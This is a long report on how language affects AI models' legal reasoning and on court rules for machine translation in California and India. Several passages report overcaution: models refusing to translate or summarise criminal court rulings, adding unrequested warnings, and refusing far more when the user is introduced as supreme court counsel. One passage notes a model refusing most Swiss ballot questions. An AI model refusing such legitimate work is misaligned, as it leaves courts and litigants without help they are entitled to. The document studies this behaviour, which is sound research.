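In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match legal rules to the right jurisdiction, meaning a country or state with its own law. They prepared 385 sets of facts that mention no country, with the correct results under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent.

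In the first task, the model answers under one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses the right set of three conclusions from ready-made combinations. In the third, it has to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion itself.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Ready-made combination | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
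| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

The last column suggests that a model can get a rule right and still attribute it to the wrong country. But the team kept a question only if three other models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the same answer and cited suitable sources. This probably removed many hard questions, which would inflate the scores on the first two tasks.

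The low scores on the third task are puzzling given the same filter, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on the questions that their successors mostly failed. Judging by its scores for each jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 usually got all three wrong when it failed. If it had only swapped the rules of two jurisdictions, it would have got the third right. Some of its failures therefore probably come from the task's format or scoring. The results for Llama 3.3, an older open model, look more like real confusion. It placed 78% of California's conclusions correctly but only 42% of China's.

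Models had trouble citing the correct legal authorities even when their conclusion was right. On the first task, the four models in the table scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 for their citations.

### Language as a hint about the country

Yang and colleagues varied the law rather than the language, and told the models which jurisdictions to consider. People who ask for legal help often don't specify a jurisdiction. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Human annotators recorded whose rules each of the 2,520 replies assumed.

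Without further instructions, models often compared several countries' rules or answered in general terms. When told to give a single answer, the models applied US rules in 74.5% of their English replies and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese replies. All seven models showed this pattern, wherever their developers were based. Across all conditions, the models from US companies applied US rules in 43% of their English replies but in under 1% of their Chinese replies.

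A Chinese-speaking tenant in California who asks a chatbot about eviction could therefore get an answer that accurately describes another country's law. The tenant may not notice, because the answer is fluent and may match what they remember from their home country.

A court could instruct its own tool to apply California law to every question. That should help, but the study didn't test it, because none of its instructions named a jurisdiction. The prompts were also bare phrases that deliberately left out the clues to location that a real question about a Los Angeles landlord contains.

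### The same law in two languages

The language of a question may matter much less when the question names the law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models about two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Each question had an Arabic and an English version.

The models correctly identified which article covers a given subject 94–100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7–40% of the time for the Saudi law. Changing the language had little effect. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did better in Arabic (64% against 55% in English, over all questions), while the other two did better in English, but these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Switching to English would help little with questions about the Saudi law, because the models lack information about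 it in either language.

The models also reported at least 80% confidence in 91% of their invented citations, so their confidence scores gave little warning of the errors. In some of the worst errors, the models attributed deadlines to articles of the law itself when those deadlines appear only in the Saudi implementing regulations.

Alrajeh reports accuracy in each language but not how often the answers to the two versions of a question agreed, so some questions may still have received different answers in each language. Usage limits also cut the test from 720 planned replies to 372, so many questions probably have a reply in only one language.

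### Law exams and older models

Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) covered more languages in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*. They tested two Gemini and two small Llama models on seven datasets, five of them legal, in a total of 15 languages. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance.

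*LEXam* (2025) collects questions from 340 exams in Swiss, European and international law. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 48% of the four-option questions correctly in English and 40% in German. On a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same model scored 73% in English and Spanish but only 56% in Thai.

Legal questions were clearly harder for that model, but the difficulty was already shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released the following year, scored 74% on the English exam questions and 51% on the German ones. The paper doesn't show that the English and German questions were translations of each other, so the 23-point gap may not be due to language. The English exams may have been easier, or covered subjects that the model knew better.

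Ioannou and colleagues also found that English answers were generally more consistent across repeated tests, but not always more accurate. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.79 out of 5 in Maltese and 3.77 in English when listing the key legal concepts in judgments of the EU's top court.

Another language model assigned those scores, so such a small lead is meaningless. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), model graders gave identical content higher marks in Hindi and Hebrew than in French or Italian. In summarising EU legislation, French scored 0.20 against 0.18 for English. Those scores come from counting overlapping words, which avoids the problem with model graders, but the lead is also small.

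### One ballot in four languages

Switzerland allows a much cleaner comparison because its government publishes an explanatory text for every federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models these texts for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told each model to answer only yes or no.

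The table shows the results for the short official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because it refused 98% of the German questions.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
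| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

If a model answered yes or no at random in each of the four languages, all four answers would match 12.5% of the time. But a model that answers no to almost everything will look consistent however it interprets the question. Grok's answers would match on about 61% of votes even if they were independent across languages, so its 83.3% match rate is less impressive than Qwen's.

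The language effects were statistically significant only for Llama and Mistral. Llama approved nearly every proposal in Italian, while Mistral rejected most in German and approved most in Romansh. These shifts didn't follow the real voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, so the models probably weren't reproducing the views of each language community.

Refusals also depended on the language. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% is based on about 28 answers. When given longer texts, Grok refused 50–73% of the French questions and 22–27% of the German ones, but under 9% in the other two languages. The consistency figures exclude refusals, so a model that answers yes in three languages and refuses in the fourth counts as fully consistent.

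Barmettler asked each question once per language, with settings that minimise randomness. The study therefore can't separate the effect of language from run-to-run disagreement, which is how often a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again in the same language. Such disagreement probably explains little of Mistral's swing from 17% to 82%, but it could explain much of the gap between 94% and 98%.

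The yes/no format may have added to the differences. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that a model's bias toward the word "no" varies by language even when its judgment of a story, measured in other ways, stays the same. A user who sees only the "no" is still misled, but fixing this would require a better question rather than a model that reasons better.

These political questions have no correct answer, and a statute limits a legal conclusion much more tightly than a booklet limits a vote. The design is still useful for law because one country's official texts describe the same proposal in several languages, and each question ends in a decision that a program can compare. A researcher could replace the booklets with Swiss statutes and a set of facts. The ballot results are probably most relevant to decisions that leave a judge wide discretion, such as sentence length.

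### What researchers haven't tested

No 2026 test appears to give a current model the same criminal case or asylum file in several languages and compare the outcomes. Legal advice in low-resource languages has hardly been tested either. *Place Matters* (2025) checked answers to everyday legal questions for invented law and compared the results for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but all its questions were in English.

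The closest test concerns Tulu, a language with a few million speakers in southern India, where the courts work in Kannada or English. Shetty, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension*, wrote 60 short complaints in Tulu and asked three small models to sort them by legal category. The models chose the right category 42–48% of the time when given the complaints in Kannada script with no other help. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 25% of the time.

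Some mistakes were close to the right answer. One model classed "Someone is living on my land without asking and won't leave" as a housing problem instead of a land dispute. Even a mistake like this could leave a litigant with the wrong form. Sorting a complaint is also much easier than deciding it.

Adding relevant documents could make the results worse. One model, Llama 3, reached 60.0% when the researchers gave it some Tulu vocabulary, including words used in the complaints. It fell to 23.3% when they also supplied passages from Kannada court documents, because it often focused on facts in those passages instead of the complaint. The other two models showed no significant drop.

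Tests outside law suggest how a model's judgment might shift with the language. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), two models rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asked four models to choose the better of two answers. Presenting the same pair in Chinese, or in a mix of Chinese and English, reversed 10.7–14.4% of the choices.

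*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) ran each simulated crisis 30 times in each language, so its larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was desperate, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese ones.

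Mistral's large model launched in at least 93% of runs in every language, but it was the least consistent model on Swiss ballots, where Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most consistent. A model's consistency on one task therefore can't be assumed for another. Part of the contrast is trivial, though, because a model that nearly always launches has little room to vary between languages.

Good results in major languages don't guarantee good results in smaller ones either. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared how often models that grade answers reach the same verdict in 22 other languages as in English. One grader, Jev, came close to GPT-6.1 in languages with plenty of data but fell further behind in most languages with little data.

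### Thin training data

There is good evidence, mostly from outside law, that models do worse in languages with little training data. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), all ten models with complete results scored higher in English than they did on average in Indian languages, but the gap was much smaller for the strongest models.

The gap between languages also depended on the skill tested. The strongest models' maths scores varied by only about three points across 12 Indian languages, while leading models' scores for following instructions varied by 8.5 to 11.6 points. A court tool may rely on an instruction such as "apply only the law in force on the date of the offence", so good maths scores in a language would not be enough to show that the tool is reliable in that language.

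*IndicDBBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It tested models on turning ordinary questions into database queries, with some background information provided. Accuracy in Indian languages was 3.7 points below English with one prompting method and 10.4 points with another. Other languages written in non-Latin scripts matched English with the first method and were 2.2 points behind with the second, so an unfamiliar script can't explain most of the gap. The paper attributes the rest to limited training data combined with Indian administrative vocabulary, which is much like that of courts.

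Training data can include little about the law even in a language that is otherwise well represented. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about India in ten languages, six models averaged about 46% on law and about 70% on commercial subjects. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, scored higher overall in Hindi (66.9%) than in English (62.2%), so English is no longer always the safest choice.

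### Words in too many pieces

Developers set a model's token vocabulary before training it. Sequences that were common in their sample text become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into many short ones. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that users can't change the vocabulary without changing the model.

A text's tokenization premium is the number of tokens it needs relative to its English translation. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer from GPT-2 and GPT-3. At that rate, a judgment that takes 10,000 tokens in English would take 190,000 in Shan. The extra tokens raise the cost and may push the end of a long document past the limit of what the model can process at once. The tokenizer is old and the case is extreme. Small languages written in the Latin alphabet have much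 lower premiums, so the problem is probably less severe for Mizo than for Shan.

Splitting words into more tokens may also harm reasoning, but this is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects in African languages. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, though only 24 were statistically significant. According to the paper, the languages whose words are split the most also tend to have the least training data, and its method can't separate the two causes. Models that write out their reasoning before answering had smaller gaps between languages.

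### Does a model work in English internally?

Several studies summarised in *LinguaMap* (2026) suggest that models convert other languages into something close to English in their middle layers, then convert back. This could matter in law when English has no exact equivalent for a legal term. For example, the French word "magistrat" covers prosecutors as well as judges, while an English "magistrate" is a judge. A model that treated the two words as the same concept could draw the wrong conclusion about a prosecutor's powers, even if the text the user sees contains no translation errors.

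The evidence that English is a model's internal language depends on the method researchers use. One common method converts the model's internal states, the numbers in a middle layer, to words as if they were its final output. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states and got three different mixtures of languages. There was more English in the results from methods that convert the states to words than from one that compares the states directly.

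*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) proposes instead that models use internal features common to all their languages and add language-specific processing near the end. These shared features need not be English, though models trained mostly on English may still favor it. None of this research traces a legal error to the middle layers, so a model's internal use of English is a plausible cause of such errors, but there is no direct evidence for it in law.

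According to *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), models by default often switch to English when they reason step by step about a question in another language. A judge who asked a question in Hindi might then get an answer in Hindi but be unable to follow the English reasoning behind it.

### Different associations

Texts in different languages describe different institutions and take different sides. This probably helps explain why the models in Wang and Suresh's test connected questions in Chinese with Chinese law. However, Wang and Suresh couldn't rule out other causes, such as hidden instructions from the companies that run the models.

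The effect extends to disputed facts. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models who deserves credit in 20 historical disputes, including the one over movable-type printing. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that the model favoured that claimant by a factor of about 1.5 to nearly 2, whichever single dispute the researchers left out. If this also happened in a contract dispute between a French and a German company, the language of the question could favour one party. Nobody seems to have tested this with legal disputes, where the case file would give the model more information.

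### Uneven safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but criminal courts routinely handle text that resembles such requests. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five similar models on 100 passages from the court's rulings, most of them about sexual offences.

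The output language strongly affected how often models refused to translate or added a warning. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests for French translations but only 1.9% for German. GPT-OSS 20B refused most often in Italian, and Qwen3 never refused. Gemma 4 rarely refused but added a warning to 41.2% of its English translations, about twice its rate in the other languages. The differences between models suggest that the cause is their training rather than the languages themselves. The researchers repeated each request three times and attributed about 27% of the variation in refusals to chance.

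Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that a user's stated job can widen the gap between languages. They asked small models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without an introduction saying the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The table shows the share of requests two of the models refused.

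| Model and language | No introduction | "Supreme court" introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 25.6% | 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B, English | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Apertus 8B, French | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Apertus 8B, German | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The other two models, from Google and Alibaba, refused under 1% of requests in every language, so a court can avoid most of this problem by choosing a different model.

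A model can refuse more often in English than in a smaller language. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. This is probably because developers do most safety training in English, so the model learns to react to particular English words. Fewer refusals may also mean weaker protection against harmful requests.

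### Translating into English first

If a model reasons better in English, a court could translate each question into English first. This helps in some tests but rarely closes the gap between languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) measured how accurately two models checked claims when they had the right evidence.

| Model and original language | Accuracy in the original | Accuracy after machine translation into English |
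|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama, Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama scored 80% on the English originals, so machine translation closed only about half the gap between its Romanian and English scores. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to lost context and oversimplification in translation.

Translating first helped much less on maths problems. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) tested three sizes of the older Qwen2.5 model and found that translating first raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 2.4 points. For the middle-sized model, it lowered accuracy in Swahili from 19.8% to 11.4%.

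The Tulu test is the closest evidence for law. When also given Kannada court documents, all three models sorted complaints significantly better in English than in Tulu. But the researchers wrote the complaints and supplied the English versions themselves. Machine translation in a court would add the errors described earlier, and a model can't recover a "not" that the translation dropped.

Translating the question into English first also requires a second translation, because the litigant needs the answer in their own language. Translation into a low-resource language is usually worse than translation out of it. Asking directly avoids both translations but relies on the model's knowledge of the original language. Direct questions are probably safer when the exact wording of a statute matters and current models handle the language well, as they do French. For a language such as Tulu, a reliable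 human translation into English is likely to help more.

A change of language can also lead a model to apply a different country's law. Translating a Chinese litigant's question into English might lead the model to apply US law, so the translated question should name the jurisdiction.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also try to remove the divergence during training. Elhady and colleagues reward a model for giving the same final answer in every language. They start with 1,000 English maths questions without answers. The model translates each question into the other languages and answers it 32 times in each. The reward for an answer *y* is log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the share of a language's answers that equal *y*, averaged over all languages.

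Suppose a model answers "18" in 75% of its English attempts and "20" in the rest. In Swahili, it answers "18" in 25% of attempts and "12" in the rest. The average shares are 50% for "18", 37.5% for "12" and 12.5% for "20". Because "18" gets the highest reward in both languages, training makes it more likely in both, even though "12" was the more common answer in Swahili.

Average accuracy on 250 maths problems not used in training rose by 7.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 15.1 for the middle one and 21.7 for the largest, which reached 76.9%. The largest model's accuracy in Telugu rose from 21.8% to 44.6%, but the middle model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%, and low-resource languages generally remained well behind. Another method, which has the model reason in English, reached 75.6% with the largest model but needed about three times as many tokens.

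The method rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct, so if a model gives the same wrong answer in most languages, training will spread that answer to the others. This is a greater risk in law than in maths. The models that Alrajeh tested invented articles of the Saudi statute in both Arabic and English, and rewarding agreement could reinforce an invented article that appeared in both languages.

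Legal answers are also harder to compare than numbers. A program can check whether two answers are both "18", but two explanations of why a contract is void may give incompatible reasons. If the training questions don't name a jurisdiction, the method would reward a model for giving one country's rule in every language. The researchers tested it on maths and science questions, not on law.

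## What checks do courts require, and do they catch the errors?

The main American and Indian rules rely on a person to check the software's output. A reviewer who knows the law and both languages can catch many errors, but such reviewers are often hardest to find for the languages that software translates worst. Nobody can correct a live translation before the listener hears it. Human interpreters make serious mistakes too, so a fair test compares the software with the help people would otherwise get.

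### What the rules require

The table compares the National Center for State Courts' guide, the US civil rights law known as Title VI, California's two provisions on generative AI, and the Indian Supreme Court's draft regulations. None of them requires a court to measure errors separately for each language.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What it covers | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for State Courts guide | No | Machine translation in state courts | A professional legal translator reviews documents |
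| Title VI | Yes, if a court receives federal funds | Services for people with limited English | Not in the law itself, but federal guidance has recommended it |
| California Rule 10.430 | Yes | Generative AI, except when judges decide cases | "Reasonable steps" to verify accuracy |
| California Standard 10.80 | No | Generative AI when judges decide cases | The same steps, as a recommendation |
| India's draft regulations | Not yet | AI in all courts and tribunals | A person verifies translated documents |

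Spulak's guide has the most detailed safeguards. It recommends that staff use a translation app in person only after the visitor has read a professionally translated notice about its limits and consented. The court should also keep a record of the software's input and output so that it can investigate complaints. Each court system's policy should list the languages in which staff may use the software, and in which settings, and explain how the court will review accuracy. The guide sets no maximum error rate.

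The guide lets staff use translation software to get a broad view of a visitor's situation before deciding what help to arrange. This is riskier than it sounds. In a similar conversation in California, an app mistranslated "DUI" as a contraceptive device.

Title VI bans discrimination based on national origin, which includes discrimination against people with limited English. According to Spulak, courts must give these people information equivalent to what English speakers receive. A notice in Armenian with the wrong hearing date fails that standard even if a person reviewed it. A court would need to know how often its information is wrong in each language to tell whether it meets the standard, but the federal guidance Spulak describes only recommends human review.

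In 2011 the US Justice Department strongly discouraged machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added", and said a qualified professional should review any translation made with software. A federal working group gave similar advice in 2021. Both documents were online in April 2025, but Spulak warned that federal guidance was changing quickly, so they may no longer reflect government policy.

### California's rule on generative AI

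California's Rule 10.430 took effect on September 1, 2025. Courts may ban generative AI, but those that allow it had to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025, according to slides from the Judicial Council of California. A report to the council (2025) proposed Standard 10.80 alongside the rule.

It is unclear whether the rule covers every kind of machine translation. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) defines generative AI as a system that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce new content, such as text, in response to user inputs. Read literally, this definition includes Google Translate as well as ChatGPT. But the advocates asked in 2026 for similar safeguards on all machine translation, which suggests they doubted that the rule already provided them.

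The ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports that the rule requires anyone who creates or uses AI material to take "reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate". A clerk can verify an English summary by reading the original, but if the clerk doesn't read Vietnamese, the only reasonable step for verifying a Vietnamese translation is to ask someone who does.

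Policies must also require disclosure when public material consists entirely of AI output, according to BABL AI's *California Judicial Council Approves Guardrails for Generative AI Use in Court System*. An AI translation might not require disclosure if a person had changed a few words, even if that person had missed the worst error.

The rule's clearest benefit for translation may be that it protects confidentiality. It bars users from entering confidential information into public AI systems, which matters because free translation services may keep the text they receive and train on it. A clerk who pasted a request for a restraining order into such a service could expose where the victim lives.

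### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) came out as a draft on June 3, and the court took comments until June 20. The regulations were still a draft on November 24, according to a Hindi news article in Jagran (2026). Even after adoption, they would apply in each High Court and the lower courts under it only from a date its chief justice chose.

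The draft allows courts to use AI to translate legal papers, including pleadings and judgments, "subject to human verification of accuracy and fidelity to the original". A reviewer can't judge fidelity from the translation alone, but the draft sets no qualifications for the reviewer. It is stricter about transcripts of court proceedings, which a designated officer must certify as accurate.

Another provision could weaken the check by letting an officer responsible for an AI tool skip verification if they record the reasons in writing. It also exempts tools used only for administrative work from case-by-case verification if court officials have certified them as reliable. The draft defines administrative work as anything other than deciding cases, so translating a judgment after the judge delivers it could qualify. It is unclear whether these exceptions would override the specific rule on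 translation.

A different provision could be too strict. The draft bans "opaque" AI from any court process that may materially affect someone's rights, and no authority may relax the ban. Neural translation software can't give reasons for its wording, so the ban, applied literally, could rule out software translation of important evidence, even if a person checks it. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they expressly permit the translation of pleadings.

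Before approving a system, a court would need an assessment of the system's training data and risk of error. A trial to measure accuracy would be optional. Every system would be audited at least once a year, and SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation software, would be reviewed within a year of the rules taking effect.

An audit could satisfy the draft with a single accuracy figure for all languages. Hindi translations vastly outnumber Khasi ones, so an average over all judgments would barely change if every Khasi translation were wrong. The draft also forbids AI that introduces bias based on language, but a court can't enforce that rule without comparing the AI's performance across languages.

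The audits would also be in-house, and the court could not give outside auditors the source code or datasets. Independent translators could still compare published judgments with the English originals, because they would need only the two texts.

### Post-editing in Orange County

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, uses post-editing for court information and documents. Its system, the Court Application for Translation, began with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages most needed there. According to the National Center for State Courts, the court customised Microsoft's Azure translator and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the quality of the translations. The court tracks errors to improve the system and puts disclaimers on translated documents.

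The court introduced the system in phases. The center advises other courts to start with "specific and limited use cases", but it doesn't say in its account whether Orange County began with low-risk documents.

The center lists lower costs and faster translation among the benefits, and the State Justice Institute, which funded Spulak's guide, also lists better accuracy. Neither gives a figure for either language. The error records could show how many critical errors the translators correct, but not how many they miss.

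Customisation can introduce errors. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* describes work by Cristina Llop, a legal expert who reviewed live translated conversations between legal staff and the public. Llop's team collected more than 8,000 expert translations of legal text, corrected the software's output by hand and retrained the model. Translation improved, but the training data repeated common legal phrases so often that the model sometimes used "petition" where "form" was correct.

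Glossaries, which tell software how to translate particular terms, had a similar problem. An entry that made "address" mean a mailing address also affected the question "What issue do you want to address?" An entry for "will", the legal document, interfered with sentences such as "I will send you this form".

A wrong term in a customised system can appear in every document until someone notices, while a human translator's slip usually affects only one. But a court that finds the system's error may be able to correct it for all future documents.

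### What reviewers can miss

Some errors are obvious from the translation alone. In the conversations that Llop reviewed, software turned a charge of battery into "loaded with a case of batteries" and a due date into a "date to give birth".

But the software also often translated "warrant" as "court order", which could leave someone unaware that the police may arrest them. Because the mistranslation is fluent and plausible, a reviewer will catch it only by comparing it with the English.

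Reviewers also need training. UNSW Sydney's *Lost in translation?* (2026) refers to unnamed studies in which people without formal training often struggled to detect machine translation errors. In the British asylum appeal, the daughter who missed the chatbot's closing offer may have been fluent in both languages, but comparing texts line by line is a separate skill.

Even a good reviewer leaves a substantial risk of error in a long document. In the Mizo test, 2.2% of the sentences selected for their legal terms contained a term whose translation changed the meaning. The table shows how review would affect that rate in a judgment with 50 such sentences, if errors occur independently.

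| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 42% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% |

These catch rates are hypothetical. Review is worthwhile at any of them, but a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would still let about one such judgment in ten reach the public with a serious error.

### Where review is hardest

Courts lack reviewers for many languages. Australian courts need interpreters in more than 175 languages, but training is available in fewer than 20, according to UNSW Sydney (2023). A court that can't find a qualified interpreter will probably struggle to find someone to check a translation, since both jobs require knowledge of the law and of both languages. Requiring review may therefore effectively ban machine translation for languages such as Mam or Triqui. If a court accepts an unqualified reviewer instead, the documents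 will come with an assurance of accuracy that the check doesn't justify.

Time also limits these checks. Post-editing saves money because correcting a draft takes less time than translating from scratch, so the more carefully a reviewer compares the draft with the original, the less the court saves. Indian courts add to the pressure to work quickly by paying vetters by the page or word.

Live speech leaves no time to review the translation, so a court can only check the logs afterwards, as California did for Spanish. Llop found that staff and visitors often believed they were exchanging information when staff had missed key facts.

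Llop recommends that staff speak in short sentences, avoid vague pronouns and confirm what the other person has understood. These steps should catch some errors, such as a wrong date. But the confirmation goes through the same software, which may repeat its mistake or hide it. If the software translated "citation" as "cita" and then translated the visitor's "cita" back as "citation", the clerk would think the visitor had understood.

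### Human interpreters make serious errors too

Human interpreters also make errors. In a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, an interpreter made more than 200 errors in the evidence of one Arabic-speaking witness. UNSW Sydney confirms that the case did not involve AI. The witness was testifying against her former husband, who faces 12 charges, including seven of aggravated servitude. The interpreter reported her as saying that he had hit one of their children with a metal bar, when she had said that he hit the television.

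Robbie (2026) reports in *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors* that the defence hired a second interpreter, who found the errors while reviewing the evidence. These errors included omissions, additions and mistranslations. The defence argued that about 100 of them were prejudicial and wanted all of the witness's evidence excluded.

Justice Champion refused and ordered a corrected transcript. It restores what the interpreter left out, replaces mistranslations with agreed wording, and includes a direction to the jury to disregard what the interpreter added. He ruled that each error had to be judged separately because errors can differ greatly in their consequences.

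The 200 errors don't give an error rate, since Robbie doesn't report how long the witness spoke. The person who counted them was also working for the defence. A shortage of interpreters is unlikely to explain the errors. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the national court standards place Arabic among the languages for which a court should easily find a certified specialist.

The errors were discovered because there was a record of what the witness said, and someone paid a second interpreter to check it. Discovering software errors in court evidence would require the same conditions.

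Poor human translation can affect written judgments too. The Supreme Court of India made its remark about every word and comma when it criticised the English translation of the trial court's decision in the *Zoharbee* inheritance case in October 2025. The case had reached the Supreme Court in 2012, seven years before SUVAS, so a person probably made the translation. The judges didn't list specific errors or suggest that the translation had changed the result.

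Working conditions can also cause interpreters to miss things. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a researcher described interpreters working over video links between English courts and prisons. Lawyers often didn't pause long enough, so the interpreters sometimes talked over other speakers or fitted fragments into short gaps. The researcher warned of a high risk of losing information.

None of these cases shows that software would have done better. Llop found that software handles fast, quiet or accented speech poorly, and an interpreter can ask a witness to repeat an unclear answer. A useful comparison would test software and interpreters on the same recordings and count the critical errors each makes.

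### Is a flawed tool better than no help?

Imperfect translation software is easiest to justify when the alternative is no language help at all. Spulak argues that AI translation can help courts cope with high demand and a shortage of interpreters, provided people review the output. Llop also sees a use for it in help centres and clerks' offices that don't have an interpreter for every case. An app that is usually right would help a visitor who may otherwise go home without filing anything because they can't ask where the self-help centre is.

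India's draft regulations adopt much of this reasoning. They set a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and require a court that restricts a system to record its reasons. Courts could find this difficult for the smallest languages. If nobody has measured a system's errors in Khasi, a court has little evidence to justify restricting it, even though the lack of evidence is itself a reason for caution.

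The main objection is that an undetected error can be worse than no translation. People who receive an order in a language they can't read know they need help, but a fluent translation with the wrong date gives them no reason to ask for it. Llop warns that people may choose the wrong legal option because they and the staff have misunderstood each other.

The amount of harm an error must do to outweigh the benefits of translation depends on the language. In the 2021 hospital study that Spulak cites, Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. If nobody notices the errors, and having no translation brings neither benefit nor harm, the Spanish errors would outweigh the benefits only if the average error did more than about 16 times as much harm as a correct translation did good (94 ÷ 6). In Armenian, the threshold would be about 1.2 times (55 ÷ 45).

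The figures are old and current software is better, but the calculation still shows why one rule for all languages is unsafe. Even a poor tool may be acceptable for directions to the bathroom, where a mistake wastes a minute, but 94% accuracy may not be enough for hearing dates, because a wrong date can lead to an arrest.

The harm from a translation error also depends on what the litigant would have done without the software. Someone who would have missed the hearing anyway loses little from a mistranslated date, but someone who would have asked a bilingual relative loses a chance to get it right. If a phone interpreter is available, the software has to be compared with the interpreter rather than with no translation.

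The SAFE-AI Task Force, which develops guidance on AI in interpreting, recommends that people be able to refuse an AI tool, confident that a human will help them promptly, and to switch to a human at any time. If no human is available, people who agree to use the tool are only choosing it over no help.

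## How should developers test a model for differences between languages?

Developers should give the model the same cases in each language, name the law that applies, and ask every question several times. If its answers still differ when it is given a faithful human translation, the language has changed its reasoning. If they differ only with a machine translation, the likely cause is a translation error. Nobody appears to have published such a test for court decisions, but researchers have tried most of its parts in other fields.

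### Writing matched cases

A matched case is a file that exists in two or more languages with the same facts, question and governing law. To compare English and Punjabi, for example, a developer could write files in both languages about bail applications in Ludhiana, a city in Punjab. Each file would include the charge, the evidence and the question of whether a court should grant bail under Indian law on a stated date. If the file doesn't specify the governing law, a model may infer a country from the language, as Wang and Suresh found with English and Chinese.

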